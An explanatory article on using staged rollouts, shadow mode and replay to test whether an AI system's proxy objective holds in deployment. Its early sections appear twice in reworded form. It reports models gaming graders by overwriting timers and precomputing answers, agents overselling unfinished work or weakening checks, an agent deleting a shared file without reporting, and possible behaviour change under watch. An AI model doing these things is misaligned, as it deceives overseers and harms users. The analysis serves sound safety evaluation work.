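# Staged rollout and shadow deployment as evidence that a proxy objective holds outside training

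## Proxy objectives, reward hacking and release in stages

In a staged rollout, the developer first runs a new system where its outputs have no effect, then gives it a small share of the real work, and widens that share as long as nothing goes wrong. AI developers adopted the practice from software companies, which have released products this way for many years, but they also use it to check for a problem that ordinary software seldom has. Developers train an AI system on something they can measure, which stands in for what they want, and the system may learn to produce good measurements without producing what they wanted. If nobody catches it doing this in the early stages, that is weaker evidence about its behaviour at full scale when the bad behaviour is rare, because a small stage can easily be too short to contain any of it.

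### Training on a stand-in

Much of what a current AI model can do comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model to make whatever scored well more likely. Training involves an enormous number of attempts, so scoring each one has to take little time and money. Checking whether an attempt achieved what developers want usually takes a lot of both. For example, whether a program works depends on how it will perform over months of use by people who haven't tried it yet.

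So developers score a related quantity that they can measure, called the *proxy objective*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the usual examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) for working code. The *intended objective* is what the developers want the system to achieve. Developers choose a proxy because it tracks the intended objective on most tasks. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that fails the intended objective, and one instance of it is a *hack*. The US standards agency NIST describes much the same thing as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

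METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. A grading program timed the kernel and compared its answer with a correct one. In 6 of 24 runs, METR found hacks such as overwriting the grader's timer or copying the grader's own answer. Overwriting the timer gives a slow kernel an excellent score without making it any faster. On another task, which asked for a faster version of a script, the model hacked all 21 runs by working out the result beforehand and storing it, so that the script only looked fast.

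In a METR experiment that Rogero reprints, asking the model not to cheat did little to reduce reward hacking. The model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had likely intended.

The training algorithm worked as designed. The hack raised the score, and training reinforces what raises the score. The same problem can arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero also cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which models trained on labelled chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia had learned to identify scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The shortcut looked like medical skill on familiar data, and only data from elsewhere could show that it was not. Releasing a system in stages is based on a similar hope that real use may reveal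 shortcuts that training could not.

### How often current models hack

The best models of late 2026 hack much less than o3 did, at least on the tests that exist. In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a reward hacking benchmark of 20 models as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The score is the share of runs in which the agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself) cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored much higher, at 18.6%, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

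In one run that Faisal describes, the agent's job was to free up space in a build cache, a store of half-finished software that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This freed the space, so the agent had succeeded at the task as written.

The 0.8% figure is a rate per task that offers the agent a shortcut, not per task in ordinary use. Gray Swan calls the benchmark's tasks ordinary, and their subject matter is, but every one includes a shortcut because otherwise there would be nothing to count. To get a rate for ordinary use, one would multiply the figure by the share of ordinary tasks that offer a similar shortcut, which nobody has published. That share may not be tiny. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan as writing that agents "meet chances like these many times a day in ordinary work".

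The figures also vary a lot with the choice of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the same model cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a rival benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the best result of any model there, and the runner-up cheated 39% of the time. The two results for Opus 5.5 differ by nearly a factor of three. Both teams were careful, and I would not call either result wrong, because the benchmarks gave the model different opportunities to cheat.

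## Proxy objectives, reward hacking and release in stages

Staged rollout puts a new system into service in steps. The developer first runs the system where its outputs have no effect, then gives it a small share of the real work, and widens that share as long as nothing goes wrong. AI developers took this practice from software companies, which have used it for many years, but they also use it to check for a problem that ordinary software seldom has. Developers train an AI system on something they can measure, which stands in for what they want, and the system may learn to produce good measurements without producing what they wanted. The rarer this behaviour is, the less the developer can conclude about full-scale use from not catching it in the early steps, because a small step can easily be too short to contain any of it.

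### Training on a stand-in

Much of what a current AI model can do comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Training takes an enormous number of attempts, so scoring has to be quick and inexpensive. Checking for what developers want usually takes more time and money. For example, whether a program works depends on how it will behave over months of use by people who have not tried it yet.

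Developers score a system on a measurable substitute, the *proxy objective*, for what they want it to achieve, the *intended objective*. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the usual examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) for working code. On most tasks, a system that does well on the proxy also does what the developers want, which is why they chose that proxy. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that fails the intended objective, and one instance of it is a *hack*. The US standards agency NIST describes much the same thing as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

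METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. A grading program timed the kernel and compared its answer with a correct one. METR found hacks in 6 of 24 runs, such as overwriting the grader's timer or copying the grader's own answer. A slow kernel that overwrites the timer gets an excellent score even though the code is no faster. On another task in the set, all 21 runs were hacks in which the model computed the result beforehand and stored it, so its script only looked fast.

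Asking the model not to cheat did little to prevent reward hacking in a METR experiment that Rogero reprints. The model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% with "Please do not cheat" added. It hacked in 95% of runs when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had likely intended.

The training algorithm worked as designed here, since the hack raised the score and training reinforces what raises the score. The same problem can arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero also cites a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues examined models trained on labelled chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia. The models had learned to pick out scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. On familiar data the shortcut looked like medical skill, and it took data from elsewhere to reveal the difference. Developers who release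 a system in stages hope that real use will reveal such shortcuts too.

### How often current models hack

The best models of late 2026 seem to hack much less than o3 did, though the tests differ. In early December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward hacking benchmark with results for 20 models. The models run as agents, working through tasks by themselves with tools, and the score is the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some other models scored much higher. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for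 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Faisal describes one of the runs, in which the agent was told to free up space in a build cache, a store of software components that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This met the literal request, which was only to free up space.

The 0.8% figure is the rate among tasks that offer the agent a shortcut, not among all tasks in ordinary use. Gray Swan calls the benchmark's tasks ordinary, and their subject matter may be, but the benchmark has to give the agent a shortcut because otherwise there would be nothing to count. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require multiplying 0.8% by the share of ordinary tasks that offer a similar shortcut, which the benchmark does not measure. That share may not be tiny. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's view that agents "meet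 chances like these many times a day in ordinary work".

The figures also vary a lot with the choice of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, with a confidence interval that Faisal puts at 1.2% to 7.8%. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the same model cheated 11% of the time. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that this was the best result of any model on CheatBench, and that the next best was 39%. The two teams' figures could both be right, because their benchmarks gave the model different opportunities to cheat.

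Records of real use avoid the need for invented scenarios, but the available ones do not measure quite the same thing as benchmarks. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), the research group Transluce examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for agents that oversold their success, for example by declaring unfinished work done, and agents that weakened the checks on their work. Severe cases of each appeared in around 2% of sessions. Some of this is reward hacking and some is plain disobedience, such as merging code without authorization, so the 2% cannot simply replace benchmark figures, though it does show that the behaviour also occurs outside tests.

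Another reason not to carry a benchmark score over to a product is that reward hacking varies with how a model was trained. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured 13 models and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that had not gone through the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, exploited its tasks far less. After its own cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on the particular training techniques as well as on raw capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A company that trains a well-behaved model further on its own proxy therefore has, in this respect, a new model. Thaman also found that models that do not hack on standard tasks may do so on harder versions, so even a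 score of zero does not rule out reward hacking.

### A support agent

Suppose a company sells a customer-support agent that reads a ticket (a customer's written request for help), looks things up, replies and closes the ticket. The company wants the agent to solve the customer's problem, but no database records whether it did. The database does record whether the customer reopened the ticket, so the company trains the agent to close tickets that stay closed for seven days. This is a sensible proxy, because a customer whose router still does not work will usually come back and complain.

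But customers also don't reopen tickets when they have given up. During training, this agent has learned to close tickets with a message that discourages people from reopening them, for instance by warning that a reopened ticket goes to the back of the queue. The router is still broken, but the ticket stays closed and the company records a success.

The agent will handle 5,000 tickets a month for each of 200 client firms, or 1,000,000 a month in total. It sends the discouraging message once in 20,000 tickets. At full scale that is 50 hacks a month, but each firm gets only about one every four months, hardly enough for a support manager to notice a pattern.

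One in 20,000 is 0.005%, or 1/160 of GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Gray Swan's benchmark. A model doesn't have to be unusually dishonest to hack this often. An agent that took shortcuts at Astra's benchmark rate would do so if one ticket in 160 gave it a suitable opening.

### The steps of a rollout

The company can test the agent in several ways before all 200 firms depend on it. The tests differ mainly in who bears the risk.

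In *shadow mode*, the company runs the candidate agent on live tickets and records its output without sending it, while the old system continues to answer customers. The risk to customers is close to nil, provided the new agent has actually been cut off from email, refunds and any other tools it could operate. The company pays to run two systems, and a second system now processes private messages.

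The names for these stages vary. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for automated workflows on the code-hosting service, starts with workflows that only report. The next stage is a "staged" mode, in which people preview the changes a workflow would make. This is the closest to shadow mode as defined above. What GitHub calls "shadow evaluation" goes further by letting the workflow make real changes to a disposable copy. This tests whether the workflow can carry out its decisions, as well as whether those decisions are reasonable. GitHub also advises teams to save what the workflow predicted at the moment of decision, because a prediction reconstructed later from logs is unreliable evidence.

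*Replay* means running the candidate on recorded past tickets. Nothing is live, so the company can do it before any launch and repeat it as often as its budget allows. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations and calls its version deployment simulation. According to AI Productivity's *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production*, OpenAI takes a conversation with identifying details removed, deletes the original response and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated monitors then scan the new response for signs of deception or manipulation. Replay again carries almost no risk of harm, apart from the handling of old private data.

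In a *canary release*, the new version handles a small share of live work while the old version handles the rest, and the company compares the two. The support agent's canary handles 10,000 tickets, 1% of a month's volume. This is the first stage in which customers receive what the agent writes, including any reward hacks. Keeping the share small and being able to switch back quickly both limit the damage.

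A *limited pilot* is full use of the system for a restricted set of users, tasks or sites before general release. The support agent's pilot covers 100,000 tickets, the number that twenty of the client firms produce in a month. The agent handles all support for the firms in a pilot, so they are fully exposed to any fault in it, while other firms are not exposed at all.

A *holdout group* is a set of users or tasks that the company keeps off the new system to compare outcomes over time. Ten firms might stay with the old agent for half a year after everybody else has moved, so the company could check whether their customers cancel less often than other firms' customers. The holdout doesn't protect firms that have already moved, and the firms in it may miss out on a better agent.

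Most of these methods come from running large software services. Canary releasing, which Jez Humble and David Farley described in their textbook *Continuous Delivery* (2010), gives a new version to a few servers or users first. It is named after the canaries that coal miners took underground because carbon monoxide overcame the birds before it overcame people. Running new code unseen on live traffic is about as old. Before Facebook opened its chat feature in 2008, its engineers had users' browsers invisibly send simulated messages to the chat servers to find out whether the servers would cope. Holdout groups come from controlled experiments, which advertisers used to measure how much a campaign had added to sales. The typical software fault in such a rollout is a crash, a slow page or a jump in error messages, which monitoring software logs as a fault, whereas it logs the support agent's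 hack as a successfully closed ticket.

Each step of a rollout is a *stage*. A stage's *exposure* is the number of tasks, conversations or hours that the system runs in it. A *clean run* is a stage in which nobody recorded a hack, though one may have occurred. At a rate of one hack per 20,000 tickets, the canary will contain 0.5 hacks on average and the pilot will contain 5.

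## The argument from a clean rollout, premise by premise

Suppose the support agent handles the pilot's 100,000 tickets and nobody records a hack. The company would like to conclude that its proxy holds outside training, meaning that a closed ticket will still usually mean a solved problem once all 200 firms use the agent. "Holds" could mean at least three things, and a clean pilot is much better evidence for some than for others.

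The *average claim*, the weakest of the three, is that doing better on the proxy objective goes with doing better on the intended objective, on average over the tasks the system will meet in deployment. The *rate claim* is that no kind of hack occurs more often than some stated rate, such as once in 10,000 tickets. The *lifetime claim* is that no severe hack occurs between the system's release and its retirement.

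An agent that sends its discouraging message once in 20,000 tickets can satisfy the average claim, since the other 19,999 customers may get excellent support. It also satisfies the rate claim if the limit is one in 10,000 tickets. But the lifetime claim is false if one discouraged customer has a dead phone line that also carries a medical alarm.

### Which proxies a system could hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition of the problem. It compares policies, where a policy gives the system's probability of taking each action in each situation. The true reward plays the part of the intended objective. Write J for the average total reward that a policy earns. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B with

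J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

The proxy is unhackable if the set contains no pair, A and B, where switching from A to B raises the score but makes the real outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can act at random, this two-room proxy becomes hackable too, because it ranks cleaning only the attic half the time (proxy score 0.5, worth 0.5 to the owner) above always cleaning only the kitchen (proxy score 0, worth 1).

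Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. If the set of policies allows small increases and decreases in action probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This remains true when only near-optimal policies are considered. Language models choose their words by sampling from probabilities, so the result makes it hard to write an unhackable proxy for one.

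Hardly any proxy is unhackable, so a rollout would be pointless if "holds" meant "unhackable". But unhackability concerns what a system could do, and the definition's inventors call it arguably too strict. They note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and they recommend validating a learned policy before deploying it, which is roughly what a staged rollout attempts.

They also proved that any finite set of policies has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that theorem. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one straight line. Two points always lie on a line, so the corrected theorem does not cover the most common comparison in a rollout, an old version against a new one.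 Ties aside, the proxy ranks the two versions either correctly or in reverse order, and the company has to measure which.

### A correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward under familiar behaviour. That behaviour comes from a *reference policy* (the paper's term is "base policy"), which for the company is the old support agent. The correlation is the ordinary coefficient, r, calculated over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces, weighted by how often they come up. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did.

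In an invented case, each agent gets 1,000 tickets. The new agent is much worse than the one in the running example, because training has taught it to send the discouraging message freely.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, stayed closed | 780 | 690 |
| Solved, reopened | 20 | 10 |
| Unsolved, stayed closed | 40 | 280 |
| Unsolved, reopened | 160 | 20 |
| Stayed closed (proxy) | 82% | 97% |
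| Solved (intended objective) | 80% | 70% |
| Correlation | 0.81 | 0.14 |

With two yes-or-no scores, the correlation for the old agent is (780 × 160 − 20 × 40) / √(800 × 200 × 820 × 180), or 0.81. The same formula gives 0.14 for the new agent. Under the old agent, 95% of the tickets that stayed closed were solved, so the company had good reason to trust the proxy. Under the new agent, 71% were solved. The company sees its score rise by 15 points, but the share of problems solved falls by 10 points, so this is reward hacking under both definitions.

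Something similar happened in all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes when cars drove much like people do. Self-driving cars optimised for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left other drivers stuck. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that when a language model was trained on legal reasoning, its proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while its true reward and the correlation between the two stayed near zero.

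Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the true reward can fall, given the correlation and the distance between the new policy's behaviour and the reference policy's. The limit applies only if every action the new policy takes is one the reference policy sometimes took in the same situation. The old agent never sent the discouraging message, so the company gets no guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation. They face the same problem, because the true reward can be arbitrarily bad for actions the reference policy never takes without affecting the correlation. No amount of data on the old agent could fix this, which is a good reason to try out the new one.

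How hard the developer optimises also matters. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls as training on the proxy continues, so a good result from an early version is weak evidence about a later one. A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, but this can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if very large errors in the proxy are common enough, some policies earn unlimited proxy reward under such a penalty and are no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured did not seem to have such errors, though they expect that future ones might.

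None of this helps much with rare hacks. Suppose the old agent starts sending the discouraging message once in 20,000 tickets, each time to a customer who would otherwise have reopened the ticket. The correlation drops from 0.8069 to 0.8067. If the agent also solves a few more problems than before, its true reward goes up, and no reward hacking has occurred under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Both formal definitions compare averages over everything a policy does, so they fit the average claim. For the rate and lifetime claims, the company has to count individual hacks.

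### The argument

Engineers who assess safety software have reasoned from failure-free tests for decades. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a standard example. If a system survives 4,602 demands without a failure, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This assumes that the assessor recognises every failure and that the tests represent real operation. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) adds that the test hardware must behave like the real hardware. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models and warns about tasks that are not independent and versions that change. In one of Zhao's examples, a customer-support model, falsely reporting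 that a problem is resolved might count as a serious failure.

For an AI system released in stages, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system's actions during the stage had real consequences.
2. The monitoring would have recorded any hack that occurred.
3. The exposure was large enough for the hack rate in question.
4. The tasks, and the system's behaviour on them, stay the same when the stage widens.
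5. The developer did not select or train this version on the stage's own results.

Nobody recorded a hack during the stage. Therefore, the argument concludes, the proxy holds at full scale.

### How each premise can fail alone

*Real consequences.* In one simulation in *Correlated Proxies*, a controller gives insulin to diabetic patients using a proxy that puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. The optimised controller tends to give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but the shortfalls add up and the patients' glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. If a hospital ran this controller in shadow mode, the old controller would keep treating the patients, so each recorded dose would look a little low but no patient would get worse. A simulator could supply the missing consequences, but only as accurately as it imitates reality. *Imperfect World Models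 are Exploitable* shows that, over a large enough set of policies, a simulator whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking will put some pair in the wrong order, except in trivial cases.

*Recording.* Suppose the company runs the support agent on live tickets for a year, but its dashboard misses every hack because it counts only reopened tickets. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a checker that misses true failures as one pessimistic explanation of a failure-free run. Running the agent for another year would not rule this out, because the dashboard would miss any new hacks too and the record would still be clean. The company needs other evidence, which it could get by phoning a sample of customers to ask whether their routers work.

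*Exposure.* Now suppose the company does phone every customer in the 10,000-ticket canary and every customer answers honestly. If hacks occur on average once per 20,000 tickets, the canary still has a 61% chance of containing none. Ordinary software has faults far rarer than this. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years. The number of tickets can also overstate the exposure. If 500 customers write in about the same power cut, the company learns less than it would from 500 unrelated problems, and Zhao warns that treating such tickets as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

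*Same tasks and behaviour.* The agent might send its discouraging message only to customers who want to cancel a subscription. If the twenty pilot firms sell furniture and many of the other 180 sell subscriptions, even a very large pilot could contain no hacks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalises this problem as a "proxy-distinguishing" shift, in which tasks where the proxy and the true goal favour different behaviour are a small share of training and a larger share of deployment. The same definition applies to a pilot and the full release. Behaviour can also change while the tasks stay the same, for instance if the model detects that it is in a closely watched pilot.

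*No selection or training on the results.* Suppose the company has twenty candidate agents, each of which hacks once in 2,500 tickets on average, and gives each one a 10,000-ticket canary. Each candidate will hack four times on average and has less than a 2% chance of a clean run, so a clean run from a single candidate would be good evidence of a lower hack rate. But with twenty candidates, there is a 31% chance that at least one has a clean run, and the company will want to release that one. Repairs cause a related problem, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood conservatively advises treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the last fix.

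### What the company may conclude if every premise is true

The argument then supports the rate claim, at a rate that depends on the exposure. A clean pilot of 100,000 independent tickets gives an upper bound of about 3 hacks in 100,000. This comfortably supports "less than once in 10,000" but not "less than once in 100,000". The bound covers all hacks together, so it also covers each kind separately, including kinds that nobody at the company has thought of. (The recording premise is doing a lot of work here, since the monitoring has to catch those as well.)

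The claim about the average also depends on how much harm a single hack can do. If the worst a hack can do is leave one ticket unsolved, hacks at the upper-bound rate lower the share of solved problems by only 0.003 percentage points. But if one hack can do enough harm to cancel out the value of 100,000 good replies, the agent could stay within the same bound and still do more harm than good on average. An agent can also be bad at its job without hacking, so the company still has to check how many problems it solves.

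For the lifetime claim, the company first has to decide what counts as severe. The formal definitions of reward hacking don't settle this, because a policy can earn less true reward than its predecessor and still do more good than harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an outcome detrimental if it is worse for people than not deploying the agent. The closer it falls to the outcome of a world with no relation to human preferences, the more catastrophic it is. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but hardly catastrophic. Severity also depends on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless developers put an astronomical amount of information about the true reward into the proxy. A less capable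 agent with an imperfect proxy can still improve on the status quo. A clean record from a weak system would therefore be poor evidence about a much stronger one trained on the same proxy.

At full scale, the pilot's upper bound still allows up to 30 hacks a month, and the pilot does not show that all of them would be mild. The agent will handle 60 million tickets over five years. Its severe-hack rate must be below about one in 1.2 billion tickets for it to have a 95% chance of completing them without a severe hack. Showing this from a clean run alone would take about 3.5 billion tickets, or 58 times as many as the agent will handle. It would be easier to stop the agent from closing any ticket about a line that carries a medical alarm.

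## Shadow mode and replayed traffic

In shadow mode and replay, the company deliberately gives up the premise of real consequences. Customers never receive the new agent's messages, so the company can run the agent on as many tickets as it can pay for. If it shadows a month of 1,000,000 tickets, the agent will write its discouraging message about 50 times, and the log will contain all 50. A canary or pilot of that size would expose a million customers to the new agent. But the log contains only what the agent wrote, and whether a message is a hack can depend on what the customer does next.

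### One ticket in shadow mode

Suppose a customer writes that her router drops the connection every evening. When her ticket arrives, the company's software sends a copy to each of the two agents and logs both replies. tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026) recommends comparing such replies before deciding whether to promote the new model.

Agents are harder to shadow than chatbots because they act before they answer. Suppose the new agent looks up a customer's contract, which is harmless. It then requests a test of her line, which may interrupt her connection even though it sounds harmless. Next it tries to credit her account, send a reply and close the ticket. The company has to decide for each tool whether the shadow agent may really use it. A sensible default is to allow lookups and block anything that changes a record or reaches a customer.

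A blocked call still needs a response, or the agent can't continue. If the software returns an error, the agent may start a repair it would never attempt in real use. If the software falsely reports that the credit went through, the agent continues, but the next lookup will show the account without the credit. Letting the agent write to a disposable copy of the accounts, as in GitHub's shadow evaluation, avoids this contradiction. The copy can also show whether two simultaneous runs would credit the account twice.

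The company then has to compare the new agent with the old one, but in shadow mode the new agent has no score even on its own proxy. The customer received the old agent's reply, so whether she reopens her ticket within seven days is information about the old agent. The company can count how often the two agents agree, but according to the documentation of ezrules, software for automated decision rules, shadow results carry no labels. A disagreement therefore doesn't show which decision was right. Agreement doesn't show that the new agent is good either. If the old agent leaves a fifth of problems unsolved, a new agent that always agreed with it would leave the same problems unsolved.

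So a person or a grading model has to review what the new agent wrote. That reviewer will catch many errors, such as instructions for the wrong router or a refund the company doesn't offer. The reviewer is less likely to catch the discouraging message, because "Reopened tickets go to the back of the queue" could be true company policy and seem useful to customers. The message is a hack because customers with broken routers read it and don't reopen their tickets, and this can't happen in shadow mode, where no customer sees it.

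### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals also use shadow mode, which they call a *silent trial*. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On held-back images from the original dataset, it had an AUC of 0.90. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients whose clinicians did not see its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

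The new patients were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.84. After retraining, the model reached an AUC of 0.92 in a second silent trial with 202 patients.

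Shadow mode works best on faults like this one. The fault affected every image, so 150 patients were more than enough to find it, and none of them were harmed. The support company could expect to find a broken link to its customer database just as quickly.

Kwong and colleagues could also check their model against a correct answer that didn't depend on it, which the support company can't do. An infant either has surgery or doesn't, whatever the silent model predicted, so the researchers could look up the decision afterwards. This check works for predictions, but not for actions that nobody carries out. Even for the kidney model, a silent trial can't measure whether infants do better when surgeons see the predictions, and the hospital's aim was to spare infants invasive tests and speed up necessary operations.

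*AI as an intervention* makes a similar distinction. It recommends using silent trials to measure a nearby outcome that correlates with the one of interest, and measuring patients' outcomes and safety directly in the final evaluation. The nearby outcome is another proxy. Few developers seem to carry out the final evaluation. HealthDay (2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues studied 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that only three had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness.

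A review led by researchers at Adelaide University found huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials and no clear guidelines for them, according to the university's statement, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A report that a system "passed a silent trial" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers compared the system's output with.

### Situations the old system never reaches

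Tasks with several steps add another difficulty. Suppose the old agent asked the customer which lights were on, but the new agent would have asked how old the router is. The log doesn't contain an answer to that question. The company can stop the test there, or it can give the new agent the old agent's question and the customer's reply and see what it does next. The second option tests the new agent only in conversations shaped by the old agent's questions.

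Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, give a formula for this difference in their work on training models to write code over several attempts. Let π be the new model, T the number of steps, and R(sₜ, aₜ) the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ. Then

J(π) = (1/T) Σₜ E[R(sₜ, aₜ)], where π has reached the situations sₜ by its own actions, and

J_step(π) = (1/T) Σₜ E[R(sₜ, aₜ)], where an older reference model has reached them.

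In both cases π chooses the action. Replaying single steps measures J_step, but full deployment depends on J. Chen and colleagues prove that J and J_step differ by at most O(T√η), where η limits how far the two models' action probabilities can diverge in any situation. The possible gap therefore grows with the length of the task. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, this one gives no guarantee for actions the reference model never takes, such as sending the discouraging message.

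If the new agent has a 2% chance of departing from the recorded path at each step, about 82% of its ten-step tasks will stay on the path to the end (0.98¹⁰), but only about 2% of its 200-step tasks will. Not every departure does harm, but after one, the recording no longer shows what the agent would have faced.

Engineers who build self-driving cars have measured this gap, because they can test a system both ways. In an *open-loop* test, the system plans a path from a recording of a human's drive, and the test scores the plan without carrying it out. In a *closed-loop* test, the system drives through a simulation, so an early mistake changes everything that follows. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems tested both ways.

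The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. Across seven systems, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was only −0.36, which could easily be chance (−1 would be perfect, since a shorter distance is better). UniAD stayed closest to the human drivers but had the second-worst driving score. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset although it received only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road.

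Newer open-loop tests check whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress towards the destination. The combined score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. That is a small sample, but it is a good reason not to dismiss open-loop tests altogether. Wang and colleagues also report a finding from Waymo, the self-driving company, that open-loop error predicts closed-loop failures fairly consistently within one family of designs but not across families. By analogy, a shadow run should be more informative about a small update than about a new kind of agent.

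The results are less encouraging for rare failures. The collision score alone correlated at only 0.45 with closed-loop driving. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so it barely distinguished them. SafeDrive had the best collision score but fell from third place in the open-loop ranking to fifth in the closed-loop ranking. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which the closed-loop test penalises as slow driving. *iPad* (2025) compared saved versions of its own driving system and found that better collision scores even went with worse closed-loop driving. It suggests this is because recorded cars do not react. If the tested car pulls out in front of one, the recorded car drives on as before, whereas a real driver might brake.

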